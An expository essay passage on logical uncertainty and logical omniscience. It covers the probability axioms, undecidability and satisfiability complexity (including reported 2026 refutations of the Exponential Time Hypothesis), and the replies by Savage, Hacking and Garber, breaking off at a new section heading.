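# Why a resource-bounded agent cannot use full logical implication, and which statements it can then give probabilities to

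## Implication, proof and probability

Suppose a person has ten seconds to bet on the last digit of the trillionth prime number. Arithmetic fixes the answer as 3, since the number is 29,996,224,275,833 (Booker, *The Nth Prime Page*). The person knows what a prime is and how to count, which is enough in principle to find the answer, but ten seconds is far too short to do the counting. They do have time to notice that a large prime cannot end in 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 or 8, because it would then be divisible by 2 or 5. That leaves 1, 3, 7 and 9, and a sensible person with no more time would probably give each a probability of one in four.

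Ordinary probability theory does not allow that judgement, because if a sentence A implies a sentence B, then B must be at least as probable as A, whether or not anyone has found the proof. The arithmetic that the person already accepts implies that the digit is 3, so 3 must have probability 1. The person is uncertain about what follows from what they already accept, which philosophers and computer scientists call logical uncertainty. In *Logical Uncertainty*, Bloom and Demski also describe it as uncertainty about computations.

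The ten-second game comes from *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*, a 2012 post by a writer who signs as Manfred, in which a robot plays for a cookie. Manfred asks what general logic would lead the robot to be indifferent between 1, 3, 7 and 9, and whether it makes sense to be indifferent between the real answer and an impossible one. Unlike the result of a coin toss, the last digit of the trillionth prime could not have been different. One commenter replied that primes spread evenly over the four endings in the long run, so guessing in this way will do well over many such questions. The even spread is a theorem and a good reason to give each ending the same probability, but it leaves open what "one in four" can mean for this particular prime.

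### True, provable and proved

In logic, a sentence is a statement in a fixed formal language that is either true or false. An axiom is a sentence accepted without proof. Rules of inference lead from accepted sentences to new ones. The best known is modus ponens, which leads from A and "if A then B" to B. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. The last sentence of a proof is a theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, a mechanical procedure must be able to recognise the axioms and rules. A machine can therefore check a proof line by line without understanding the subject.

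The conditional "If A then B" is a single sentence, while implication is a relation between two sentences. A implies B when B must be true if A is. This relation is not causal. Jaynes (2003), in *Probability Theory*, takes A to be "it will start to rain by 10 a.m." and B to be "the sky will become cloudy before 10 a.m." A implies B, though rain at 10 a.m. does not cause clouds at 9:45. It also follows that if B is false, A is false, so if the sky does not become cloudy before 10 a.m., it will not start to rain by then.

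A sentence is *true* if things are as it states. It is *provable* if a proof exists, and *proved* once somebody has found one, so whether it is proved depends on who is reasoning and when.

The Riemann hypothesis shows how long a sentence can be provable without being proved. Conjectured in 1859, it concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it bears on how often primes occur. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, released a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland (2026) found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. So the hypothesis followed from standard axioms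 throughout the 167 years in which nobody had published a proof.

People can also be confident that a sentence is true while doubting that anyone will prove it soon. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true. Yet forecasters with strong records gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include this hypothesis, before the end of 2026. These views are compatible because the mathematicians were judging whether the hypothesis was true, while the forecasters were judging whether a proof would be found in time.

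More time does not make every true statement provable. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic has sentences it can neither prove nor refute. Some truths of arithmetic have no proof even in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are more than enough for all ordinary mathematics. A missing truth can always be added as a new axiom, so "provable" always means provable in a particular system. The last digit of the trillionth prime can be proved, because a finite calculation determines it and could be written out as a proof.

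### What the probability axioms require

Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability theory its standard axioms in 1933, for sets of outcomes such as the faces of a die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives a counterpart for sentences, in which a function P assigns a number to each sentence under three conditions:

1. P(A) ≥ 0 for every sentence A.
2. P(T) = 1 if T is a logical truth, such as "A or not-A".
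3. P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B are logically incompatible, meaning that they cannot both be true.

Probabilities that obey these conditions are coherent. The demand about implication takes a few lines to derive. A and not-A are incompatible, and "A or not-A" is a logical truth, so P(A) + P(not-A) = 1. Neither number can be negative, so no probability exceeds 1. Now let A imply B. Then A and not-B cannot both be true, and the third condition applies to them:

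P(A or not-B) = P(A) + P(not-B) = P(A) + 1 − P(B)

The left-hand side is at most 1, and therefore P(A) ≤ P(B).

If A and B are logically equivalent, each implies the other, so the inequality holds in both directions and P(A) = P(B), no matter how different the two sentences look.

Suppose an agent gives probability 1 to every axiom of arithmetic, and let T be a theorem. A proof of T is finite, so it uses only finitely many axioms. Let K be the conjunction of those axioms. The probability that K is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each of those axioms is false, which is zero, so P(K) = 1. Since K implies T, 1 = P(K) ≤ P(T), so P(T) = 1. By the same reasoning, every sentence that the axioms refute gets probability 0.

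This derivation does not assume that anyone has found a proof. "Implies" refers to the logical relation, whether or not anyone knows that it holds. The demand is already present in the second and third conditions, because nobody can apply them without knowing which sentences are logical truths and which pairs are incompatible. The bettor's four probabilities of 1/4 add up to 1 and look consistent with one another, but they conflict with the bettor's certainty about arithmetic.

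A small sum shows the certainty passing from axioms to theorem. Formal arithmetic writes numbers with 0 and a symbol S for "the successor of", so that 2 is SS0 and 4 is SSSS0. Two axioms govern addition: x + 0 = x, and x + Sy = S(x + y). Three instances of them are enough to prove that 2 + 2 = 4:

- (a) SS0 + 0 = SS0
- (b) SS0 + S0 = S(SS0 + 0)
- (c) SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0)

Putting (a) into (b) gives SS0 + S0 = SSS0, or 2 + 1 = 3. Putting that into (c) gives SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0.

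Manfred translates "A implies B" into the equation P(A and B) = P(A). By the product rule of probability, P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A). In this example, A is (a) and (b) together, and B is the statement 2 + 1 = 3. A has probability 1, so "A and B" has probability 1, and so does B. By the same step, with B and (c) as the premises, the statement 2 + 2 = 4 also has probability 1.

As Jaynes notes, a chain of such steps can be any length and its conclusion is still exactly as certain as its premises. This holds only if the premises are fully certain. If (a), (b) and (c) each had probability 0.99, the axioms would guarantee only a probability of at least 0.97 for the sum, and for a proof from a hundred such premises the guaranteed minimum would be zero.

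### Logical omniscience

An agent whose probabilities meet these demands is logically omniscient, meaning that it is certain of every logical consequence of what it is certain of. This assumption is easy to overlook in textbook examples with dice and urns, where the consequences are obvious, but it matters whenever they are not. Bloom and Demski point to Bayesian reasoning, in which one revises the probability of a hypothesis based on how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Someone who cannot work out what the hypothesis implies cannot determine how probable it makes the evidence.

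A coherent agent can still be uncertain about some mathematical statements. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) describes a reasoner who accepts the usual axioms of arithmetic and only later comes to believe that they are consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, those axioms cannot prove their own consistency if they are consistent, so the reasoner can coherently give their consistency a probability between 0 and 1. But an agent that accepts the axioms cannot coherently be uncertain about the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π, which is Yuan's main example and is related to one that the statistician Leonard Savage raised in 1967. The agent must give one of the ten possible digits probability 1, although almost everybody would give each of them about one chance in ten.

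Mathematicians routinely use probabilities between 0 and 1 that coherence rules out. Yuan mentions the rule that a large number N, not yet tested for divisibility, has a chance of about 1/ln N of being prime. Near the trillionth prime, that chance is about 1 in 31, or about 1 in 12 for a number that ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. These estimates are useful, even though the only coherent probabilities that a particular number is prime are 0 and 1.

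Logical omniscience also rules out a kind of learning. In a comment on Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield imagines someone who is 50% sure of a formula they have worked out for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off. A friend points out that when the height is set to zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. A correct formula was certain to pass this test. Suppose there was also a 10% chance that the formula was wrong but would pass anyway. The probability of passing was then 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the person's confidence should rise to 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%. This is an ordinary use of Bayes' rule and seems the right response. An omniscient agent could not make this update, because it would have known from the start both whether the formula was correct and whether it passed.

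### Why degrees of belief should be probabilities

One response is to drop the probability axioms for mathematical statements. The best-known reason to keep them is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee the agent a loss.

In Jaynes's rain and clouds example, an agent that gives rain by ten a probability of 0.5 but clouds before ten only 0.3 will pay 50 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and will sell for 30 pence a ticket worth £1 if clouds appear. If a bookmaker takes both offers, the agent is immediately 20 pence down. If it rains, there are also clouds, so the agent collects £1 and pays out £1, and is still 20 pence down. The loss is the same if there is neither rain nor clouds, because no more money changes hands. If there are clouds but no rain, the agent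 pays out £1 and loses £1.20 in total. The agent loses in every case because it has set P(A) > P(B), where A (rain) implies B (clouds).

The bookmaker in this story needs no special knowledge, because anybody can see that rain implies clouds. But a bookmaker would have to know that the digit is 3 to be sure of taking money from the person betting on the trillionth prime. It is less clear whether that kind of loss shows that the bettor is irrational.

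Two theorems support the axioms in other ways. The physicist Richard Cox derived the rules of probability from general requirements on degrees of plausibility, including that they be real numbers and that different ways of reaching a conclusion agree. His theorem gives a reason why beliefs should obey these particular rules, and Jaynes built a whole account of reasoning on it. Savage started from an agent's preferences among bets. If these satisfy certain consistency conditions, the agent acts as if it had probabilities and were maximising expected utility, even if it stores no numbers. Savage's theorem is therefore useful for answering somebody who doubts that an agent needs probabilities at all.

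Manfred holds that the conditions of both theorems apply to bets on arithmetic as well as to other bets. On this view, the robot in the ten-second game cannot avoid acting as if it had probabilities for the last digit, and if it could run for long enough, all but one of them would be 0. The view is attractive because the robot has to choose something. But the theorems' rules lead to omniscience, so an agent that cannot be omniscient cannot adopt all of them.

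Such an agent is resource-bounded: it has limited time, memory or number of proof steps. If it could use every implication, it would already know the last digit of the trillionth prime. But without any implications to connect its probabilities, it could be surer of rain than of clouds and have no way to notice the mistake. It needs something in between, so we must settle first which implications it may use, and then which sentences can have probabilities. The player with ten seconds has no proof that the trillionth prime ends in 3, and no proof that it doesn't. If the player also can't work out what the sentence implies, it is not obvious that they are giving a probability to a claim about a number rather than to a row of symbols.

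## What drawing every consequence would cost

The player in the ten-second game lacks only time, since a faster player could find the last digit of the trillionth prime by counting primes one after another. The 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π can also be calculated in principle, but every known method takes at least about 10<sup>100</sup> steps, more than any physical computer will complete. Deciding whether one sentence implies another is harder still, because no algorithm can do it correctly in every case, even with unlimited time and memory. Logicians proved this in the 1930s, and in 1971 a computer scientist showed that even much simpler implications probably take a great deal of computation to check.

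### Questions that no algorithm answers

Logicians call a sentence independent of the axioms if the axioms neither prove nor refute it. Gödel discovered such sentences in 1931. A coherent agent can be uncertain about an independent sentence, but it cannot learn about the sentence by doing mathematics. The agent already gives every theorem probability 1, the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in *Bayesianism in Math* (2021), and conditioning on something with probability 1 changes none of its probabilities. Shalizi concludes that the coherent agent is a very bad model of a human mathematician.

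An agent that does not know all the theorems can search for them mechanically. It lists every string of symbols in order of length, checks whether each one is a proof, and records the last line of each proof. This search eventually finds every theorem. To settle a sentence S, the agent waits for either S or not-S to appear. If S is independent, neither appears and the agent waits forever. A test that shows in advance whether a proof exists would help.

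In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that there is no such test for first-order logic, which has "for every" and "there is" as well as "and", "or" and "not". A first-order sentence is valid if it is true whatever its names and predicates refer to, and Gödel had already shown that the valid sentences are exactly the ones with proofs. Since A implies B exactly when "if A then B" is valid, a test for validity would also be a test for implication.

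The modern version of Turing's argument supposes that a program H could tell, for any program and any input, whether the program would stop. Then somebody could write a program D that takes the text of another program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D then runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D runs on its own text, it stops exactly if H outputs no, so H is wrong about D, and no such H can exist. Turing also showed how to write, for each program, a first-order sentence that is valid exactly if the program stops. A program that could test any first-order sentence for validity could therefore do what H was supposed to do, so no such test can exist either.

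This rules out the natural method of assigning probabilities by listing every complete description of how things might be and dividing the probability among them. *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (Huang, 2020) uses descriptions of this sort, and there are only finitely many for any fixed depth of nested "for every" and "there is". But some describe impossible worlds, and no algorithm can identify all of these because validity is undecidable.

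An agent also cannot calculate how long to search before giving up. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every theorem with n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. An agent could then test any sentence of n symbols by checking whether any string of up to f(n) symbols proves it. There are finitely many such strings, so the test would always finish, and if none of them was a proof, the sentence would not be a theorem. This would be an algorithm for provability, which Church and Turing showed is impossible, so f cannot exist. For any computable function, even 2 to the power of 2<sup>n</sup>, some theorem has no proof within the length the function allows, and an agent that stops searching at that length will miss it.

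### Why no machine can compute coherent probabilities for arithmetic

Perhaps an agent could skip the proofs and calculate the probabilities directly. If it is certain of the axioms, coherence requires it to give probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every sentence that the axioms refute. Proving that no algorithm can do this requires two sets that no algorithm can separate, which logicians call recursively inseparable. It isn't enough that no algorithm can identify the theorems, because P might also give probability 1 to some sentences that have no proof, and then checking whether P(S) = 1 would not identify the theorems.

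We can number all the programs and run each one on its own number. A program may answer "yes", answer "no", or do neither. Let Y be the set of programs that answer "yes", and N the set that answer "no". No program is in both.

1. *No algorithm separates N from Y.* A separating program would always stop with an answer. It would answer "yes" for every member of N and "no" for every member of Y, and it could give either answer for the rest. Suppose program d did this, and give it the number d. If it answers "no", then d is in N, so it should have answered "yes". If it answers "yes", then d is in Y, so it should have answered "no". Both answers are wrong, so there is no such program.

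2. *Each program has a matching sentence of arithmetic.* Numbers can encode the steps of a calculation. For each program e, let S<sub>e</sub> be the sentence "given its own number, program e answers 'no' at some step, and does not answer 'yes' at that step or earlier". If e is in N, its run is a finite calculation, and writing out the run proves S<sub>e</sub>. If e is in Y, it answers "yes" at some step t. Checking the steps up to t shows that none of them gives a "no", and every later step comes after a "yes". So the axioms refute S<sub>e</sub>.

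3. *A computable P would separate N from Y.* Suppose a program could calculate P(S), to any accuracy we like, for every sentence S. Given e, write down S<sub>e</sub> and calculate P(S<sub>e</sub>) with an error of less than a quarter. Answer "yes" if the result is above one half and "no" otherwise. For e in N, S<sub>e</sub> is a theorem with probability 1, so the answer is "yes". For e in Y, the probability is 0 and the answer is "no". The procedure always stops, so it separates N from Y, which step 1 showed to be impossible.

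The proof assumes that the axioms are consistent, since inconsistent axioms would both prove and refute every sentence. It requires only that P assign 1 to theorems and 0 to refutable sentences. It does not depend on the values of independent sentences or on whether the probabilities of incompatible sentences add up, so dropping the addition rule would not help. A faster machine would not help either, because the proof already allows any finite amount of time for each sentence. A machine could still approach such a P in the limit by repeatedly revising its numbers, provided it does not have to report when a number is final.

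As another way out, Shalizi considers giving probabilities only to sentences that are easy to deduce from the axioms or from known results. The probability of a harder sentence would then lie between those of the easy sentences that imply it and those of the easy sentences it implies. But every easy sentence is a theorem or the negation of one, with probability 1 or 0, so these limits are not much use.

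### The cost of "and", "or" and "not"

An agent can avoid undecidability by ignoring "for every" and "there is". It then treats a sentence such as "the trillionth prime ends in 3" as an atom, a single unit whose inner structure it doesn't use, and considers only how "and", "or" and "not" combine the atoms. A truth table always determines whether one combination implies another. Each row assigns true or false to every atom, and A implies B if B is true in every row where A is true.

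The number of rows doubles with each additional atom. For 30 atoms there are 2<sup>30</sup> = 1,073,741,824 rows, and a computer that checks a billion rows a second needs about one second. For 300 atoms there are about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> rows, and the same computer would need more than 6 × 10<sup>73</sup> years. A computer a billion times faster would still need more than 6 × 10<sup>64</sup> years.

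Often an agent does not need the whole truth table. Let A be "(p or q) and (not-p or r)", and let B be "q or r". A implies B unless some row makes A true and B false. B is false only if q and r are both false. Then p must be true, because A requires p or q. But A also requires not-p or r, so r must be true, which contradicts the first step. These three steps rule out all eight rows, so A implies B.

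Computer scientists call a sentence satisfiable if it is true in at least one row. A implies B exactly when "A and not-B" is not satisfiable, so any test for satisfiability also tests for implication. If a sentence is satisfiable, a single row proves it, and a computer can check that row quickly. Problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable evidence make up the class NP. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that every problem in NP converts quickly into it. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. That problem and tens of thousands of others are equivalent to satisfiability, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does.

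If A does not imply B, a single row of the truth table in which A is true and B is false proves it. If A does imply B, nobody knows whether there is always a short proof. Implication between and/or/not sentences is coNP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem whose "no" answers have short proofs.

### The 2026 algorithm for 3-SAT

Cook's theorem relates the amounts of computation these problems need, but doesn't give a figure for any of them. Most work on the figures concerns 3-SAT, in which the sentence is a list of clauses joined by "and", and each clause uses "or" to join at most three atoms or negated atoms. Any and/or/not sentence can be converted to this form without growing much. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard method for long clauses, which adds a new atom z for each "x or y", with three clauses that make z true exactly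 when x or y is true.

With n atoms, trying every row takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps. John D. Cook (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer reduced this to about 1.618<sup>n</sup>. Later work reduced it to about 1.307<sup>n</sup>. For 300 atoms, the number of steps falls from 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>62</sup> and then to 8 × 10<sup>34</sup>. But each additional atom still multiplies the work by a fixed factor. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that no algorithm could avoid this. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis is that, for some constant c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2<sup>cn</sup> steps in the worst case.

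The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, with a proof in Lean, and Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. An internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both algorithms solve 3-SAT in 2<sup>o(n)</sup> steps, meaning the exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero as n grows. They also count the rows that make the sentence true, which is harder than finding out whether there is one. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and John D. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation a month later.

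The exponent shrinks very slowly. Apart from a much smaller factor, Fortnow gives the running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as

2<sup>O(n log log n / √log n)</sup>

where the O stands for an unstated constant. Suppose that the constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2. For 300 atoms the exponent would be about 1.06n, which is worse than trying every row. It would be 0.66n for 2<sup>100</sup> atoms and 0.13n for 2<sup>10,000</sup> atoms.

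The real thresholds are even higher. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every row unless the input has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> atoms and clauses, so it saves no work on any input that fits in a computer's memory. Majdoddin's *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates the input size at which Anthropic's algorithm becomes faster than the best earlier ones. For sentences with as many clauses as atoms, Majdoddin's improvements lowered that size from 2<sup>33,858</sup> clauses to about 2<sup>420</sup>, a number with 127 digits. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is 2 to the power of 8.6 billion atoms.

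So the discovery makes no practical difference to a resource-bounded agent, but it does change what can correctly be said about implication. Many older works state that deciding implication between and/or/not sentences takes exponential time. This was only ever a conjecture, though a widely trusted one, and it is now out of date. For sentences of length L in clause form, Brunner and colleagues report a bound of 2<sup>O(L / √log L)</sup> steps. They recommend going back to a weaker hypothesis, proposed by Stearns and Hunt in 1990, that no algorithm can reduce the exponent to L raised to a power smaller than 1, such as L<sup>0.99</sup>. The new algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis. If clauses can have any length, it is still unknown whether any algorithm can reduce the exponent from n to a fixed fraction of n, such as 0.99n.

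Whether P equals NP also remains open. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of the input. If P = NP, an algorithm can decide implication between and/or/not sentences in polynomial time. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof from either a person or a machine. He adds that neither answer would settle what programs can do in practice. The algorithms could be too slow to use even if P = NP, and if P ≠ NP, programs could still work well on the problems people care about.

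Such programs already exist. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the new algorithm will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind the standard programs. Cook's theorem concerns an algorithm that must be right about every sentence, including the hardest. A bounded agent may therefore be able to settle most of the and/or/not implications it meets, though the theorem gives reason to doubt that it could guarantee to settle all of them.

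Even a fast algorithm for every problem in NP would not overturn the undecidability results of the 1930s. Fortnow notes that if P = NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. Whether a sentence has a proof of at most a million symbols is a question in NP, because a proposed proof can be checked quickly. But the question of whether it has a proof of any length is not in NP, because no computable function limits how long the proof might be.

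### Checking a finite list of probabilities

A more modest agent might give probabilities to only a few and/or/not sentences and check only whether they are coherent. Comparing the sentences in pairs can miss an incoherence. Suppose the agent gives p a probability of 0.7, q 0.6, and "p and q" 0.2. "p and q" implies both p and q, and it is less probable than either, as it should be. But p without q must then have probability 0.5, and q without p must have 0.4. Adding the 0.2 for both gives a total of 1.1, so the probabilities are incoherent. Raising the probability of "p and q" to 0.3 makes them coherent, with 0.3 for both, 0.4 for p alone, 0.3 for q alone and 0 for neither.

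A list is coherent if a total probability of 1 can be spread over the rows of the truth table so that every sentence on the list gets its stated probability. Checking this is called probabilistic satisfiability, and it includes ordinary satisfiability as a special case. Suppose a list has a single entry, P(F) = 1, where F is any sentence built with "and", "or" and "not". If F is true in some row, putting all the probability on that row gives F probability 1, so the list is coherent. If F is true in no row, its probability must be 0, so the list is incoherent. Anyone who can check even one-entry lists for coherence can therefore solve every satisfiability problem.

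Testing whether A implies B amounts to testing whether P(A) = 1 and P(B) = 0 are coherent together. They are coherent exactly when some row of the truth table makes A true and B false, that is, when A does not imply B. Baldi and Hosni (2022), in *A Logic-Based Tractable Approximation of Probability*, object to the demand that P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B, because the deduction from A to B may be hard to find and a realistic agent may therefore be unable to comply.

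Probabilities do not make the problem much harder than satisfiability, though. Baldi and Hosni cite the result that the problem remains NP-complete even when the agent states linear constraints, such as "P(A) is at least twice P(B)", instead of exact values. With 300 atoms, a solution assigns a probability to each of 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> rows, but a list of 20 exact probabilities gives only 20 equations, plus one more to make the total 1. By a standard fact about linear equations, if these have a solution without negative numbers, they have one in which at most 21 rows get any probability. Those rows and their probabilities are short evidence that the list is coherent, and a computer can check them with simple arithmetic.

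There may be no equally short evidence that a list is incoherent. An incoherent list always exposes the agent to a Dutch book, but the bookmaker has to find the bets and then check that the agent loses in every row. In the rain and clouds example, the bookmaker had three cases to check. With 300 atoms and no shortcut, there are about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, so a bookmaker with the same resources as the agent may be no more able to discover the mistake.

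## Savage, Hacking and Garber, 1967 to 1983

Savage's theorem about preferences is one of the main reasons for thinking that a sensible bettor has probabilities, but Savage was unhappy with the arithmetic the theory demands. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), Savage describes a person who must bet money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, this person has to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

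Suppose that a correct guess wins £10 and the computation costs £50. A guess is worth £1 on average and knowing the digit is worth £10, so computing it adds only £9 and it is more sensible to guess. The theory cannot represent this reasoning, because a coherent agent is already certain of the digit and would expect to gain nothing from the computation, whatever its price.

Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox but could not prove it. One possible source of paradox is that working out whether a computation is worth the effort also takes thought, and so does working out whether that thought is worthwhile.

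De Finetti treated this kind of uncertainty like any other. In a 1974 preface, which Bayesian Spectacles quotes in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, he groups a computation that we will not or cannot carry out with an unforeseeable future and a forgotten past. This view is natural, but it leaves open which axioms the uncertain person should obey.

### Hacking's reply

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same journal volume with *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), which distinguishes three cases. In the first, which is Savage's, the bettor knows an algorithm for finding the digit and only has to run it. In the second, an algorithm exists but the person doesn't know it, like a child who must find the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462 but has never learned Euclid's method. In the third, the question belongs to a family that no algorithm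 can settle, such as questions about whether a given first-order sentence is valid.

Only Savage's bettor can weigh the effort of computing an answer against a prize. The child cannot do this with Euclid's method, and nobody can do it for a question that no algorithm answers. People still have reasonable opinions about such questions, so a theory that accounted only for computing time would leave out a good deal of mathematics.

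Hacking's remedy is to treat mathematical discovery the same way as empirical discovery. In one of Hacking's examples, you dip a bent wire in soapy water, and the film that forms across it settles into a shape whose area no small change would reduce. Calculating that shape can be very hard, but anyone can see it by looking at the film. The other example is a machine that multiplies binary numbers using only switches. A person who reads off the result learns some arithmetic by observing a physical object. Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), adds the question of which blackjack strategy does best against a dealer who follows fixed rules. People have answered this mathematical question by having computers play many hands.

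If the two kinds of discovery are alike, then so are the two kinds of ignorance. As Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), puts it, failing to know the least prime above one million should be no more irrational than failing to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. (The prime is 1,000,003.)

Hacking therefore rewrites the axioms in terms of what the agent knows. A sentence is possible for an agent, on this account, unless the agent knows that it is false. In a version close to the one Eells gives, the conditions are:

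1. P(A) ≥ 0 for every sentence A.
2. P(A) = 1 if the agent knows that A is true.
3. P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if the agent knows that A and B are not both true.

The requirement that P(A) ≤ P(B) when A implies B came from applying the addition rule to A and not-B. Under Hacking's conditions, an agent has to apply the rule only if it knows that A and not-B cannot both be true. The ten-second bettor can therefore give 1, 3, 7 and 9 a probability of 1/4 each without breaking any rule.

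This works only with a strict notion of knowledge, which Hacking calls the examiner's view. Hacking points out that someone can know that modus ponens is valid, know how to use it, know A and know "if A then B", and still not know B because they have never put the two together. An examiner gives no marks for an answer that the candidate could have derived but didn't. Most of the theory depends on this strictness, because some complete systems of first-order logic have modus ponens as their only rule. If agents automatically knew whatever followed from one application of it, they would also know whatever followed from two, and so on, so an agent that knew the axioms would know every valid sentence. Hacking's agent fully accepts modus ponens but has applied it only a limited number of times.

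Hacking also attaches probabilities to sentences rather than to the propositions they express. Philosophers usually treat logically equivalent propositions as identical, and on that view an agent could not know one without knowing the other.

### A Dutch book over an unknown implication

Suppose A implies B, but the agent doesn't know it. The agent prices a ticket on "not A" at 0.50 and a ticket on "A and B" at 0.25, where each ticket pays 1 if its sentence is true. A bookmaker buys both tickets from the agent for a total of 0.75.

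| Case | Agent pays on "not A" | Agent pays on "A and B" | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is false | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| A and B are both true | 0 | 1 | −0.25 |
| A is true and B is false | 0 | 0 | +0.75 |

The agent thinks it has sold the tickets at a fair price because it gives the last row a probability of 0.25, and a 25% chance of winning 0.75 exactly balances a 75% chance of losing 0.25. But A implies B, so the last row cannot happen. One of the two tickets must pay, and the agent is certain to lose 0.25.

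The usual version of the argument treats the agent's loss as proof of irrationality because the bookmaker needs only logic, not inside information about the world. Hacking does not accept that knowing logic differs from having inside information. If discovering that A implies B is like discovering who won a race, then a bookmaker who knows it has inside information, and losing money to that bookmaker does not show that the agent is irrational. A fair bookmaker knows no more than the agent does, and so cannot rule out the last row either.

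Hacking also changes the payoff rule so that a bet pays only once somebody finds out the truth. If someone discovers that A is true but nobody has yet settled B, the ticket on "not A" is worthless, and the bookmaker cannot cash the ticket on "A and B" without establishing B, for example by proving that A implies it. Until that happens, the agent still has its 0.75. The agent can therefore plausibly come out ahead, so the two bets no longer guarantee a loss. If somebody does settle everything, the agent finishes 0.25 down, as before. The payoff rule explains why the agent had no reason to refuse the bets, though it doesn't protect the agent from a better mathematician.

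The rule also makes prices harder to interpret. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of a conjecture and thinks that, whether it is true or false, there is a 10% chance that someone will settle it before the bets expire. A ticket on the conjecture is then worth 0.09 and a ticket on its negation 0.01. These prices add up to only 0.10 because they measure the chance that someone will find each sentence to be true, rather than the chance that it is true. Returning the stakes when the question stays open restores the prices to 0.90 and 0.10. But if the agent is certain that nobody will ever settle the question, it expects every such bet to be refunded and has no reason to prefer one price to another.

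Eells thinks that Hacking's axioms are much too weak. If the bookmaker may know no more than the agent, no permitted bookmaker can exploit an agent that is unaware of its own incoherence, so rationality amounts to not knowing that you are incoherent. Someone who is surer of rain than of clouds, and has never considered how the two are related, would count as rational. In effect, the agent decides how simple a logical fact must be before it has to notice it. Pettigrew's *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020) extends Hacking's approach with rules for learning logical facts, which the weakened axioms alone do not provide.

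### Old evidence

Garber came to the problem from the philosophy of science. In 1980 Clark Glymour had pointed out that scientists often support a new theory with evidence that everyone already has. One of Einstein's arguments for general relativity in 1915 was that it explained why the point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts a little faster than Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers had known about this discrepancy for more than half a century.

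On the standard Bayesian account, evidence E supports a theory T if P(T given E) is greater than P(T). But if E is already certain, then P(E) = 1 and

P(T given E) = P(T and E) / P(E) = P(T)

so old evidence can never support a new theory. That is plainly the wrong result for Mercury.

Garber argues that Einstein became more confident in his theory because he discovered that it implied Mercury's observed motion. The discovery was about logic, since Einstein already knew how Mercury moved. A logically omniscient physicist could never make such a discovery, because they would know what a theory implied as soon as anyone stated it. Many philosophers had accepted omniscience as a simplification that did no harm outside mathematics. If Garber is right, the assumption also distorts the account of ordinary empirical science.

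I. J. Good had already suggested how an agent might learn an implication. On discovering that T implies E, the agent sets P(E given T) to 1 and then adjusts its other probabilities until they are coherent again, or as close to coherent as it can make them. Garber objects that the agent can make this adjustment in many ways. Some raise the probability of T and others lower it, and Good gives no rule for choosing among them. The proposal also fails when E is old evidence, which is the case at issue, because P(E given T) is then already 1 and there is nothing to adjust.

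The alternative is to treat "T implies E" as evidence and update on it by the usual rule, replacing P(T) with P(T given that T implies E). This requires the agent to give "T implies E" a probability between 0 and 1 beforehand, which seems to violate coherence.

### Implications as atoms

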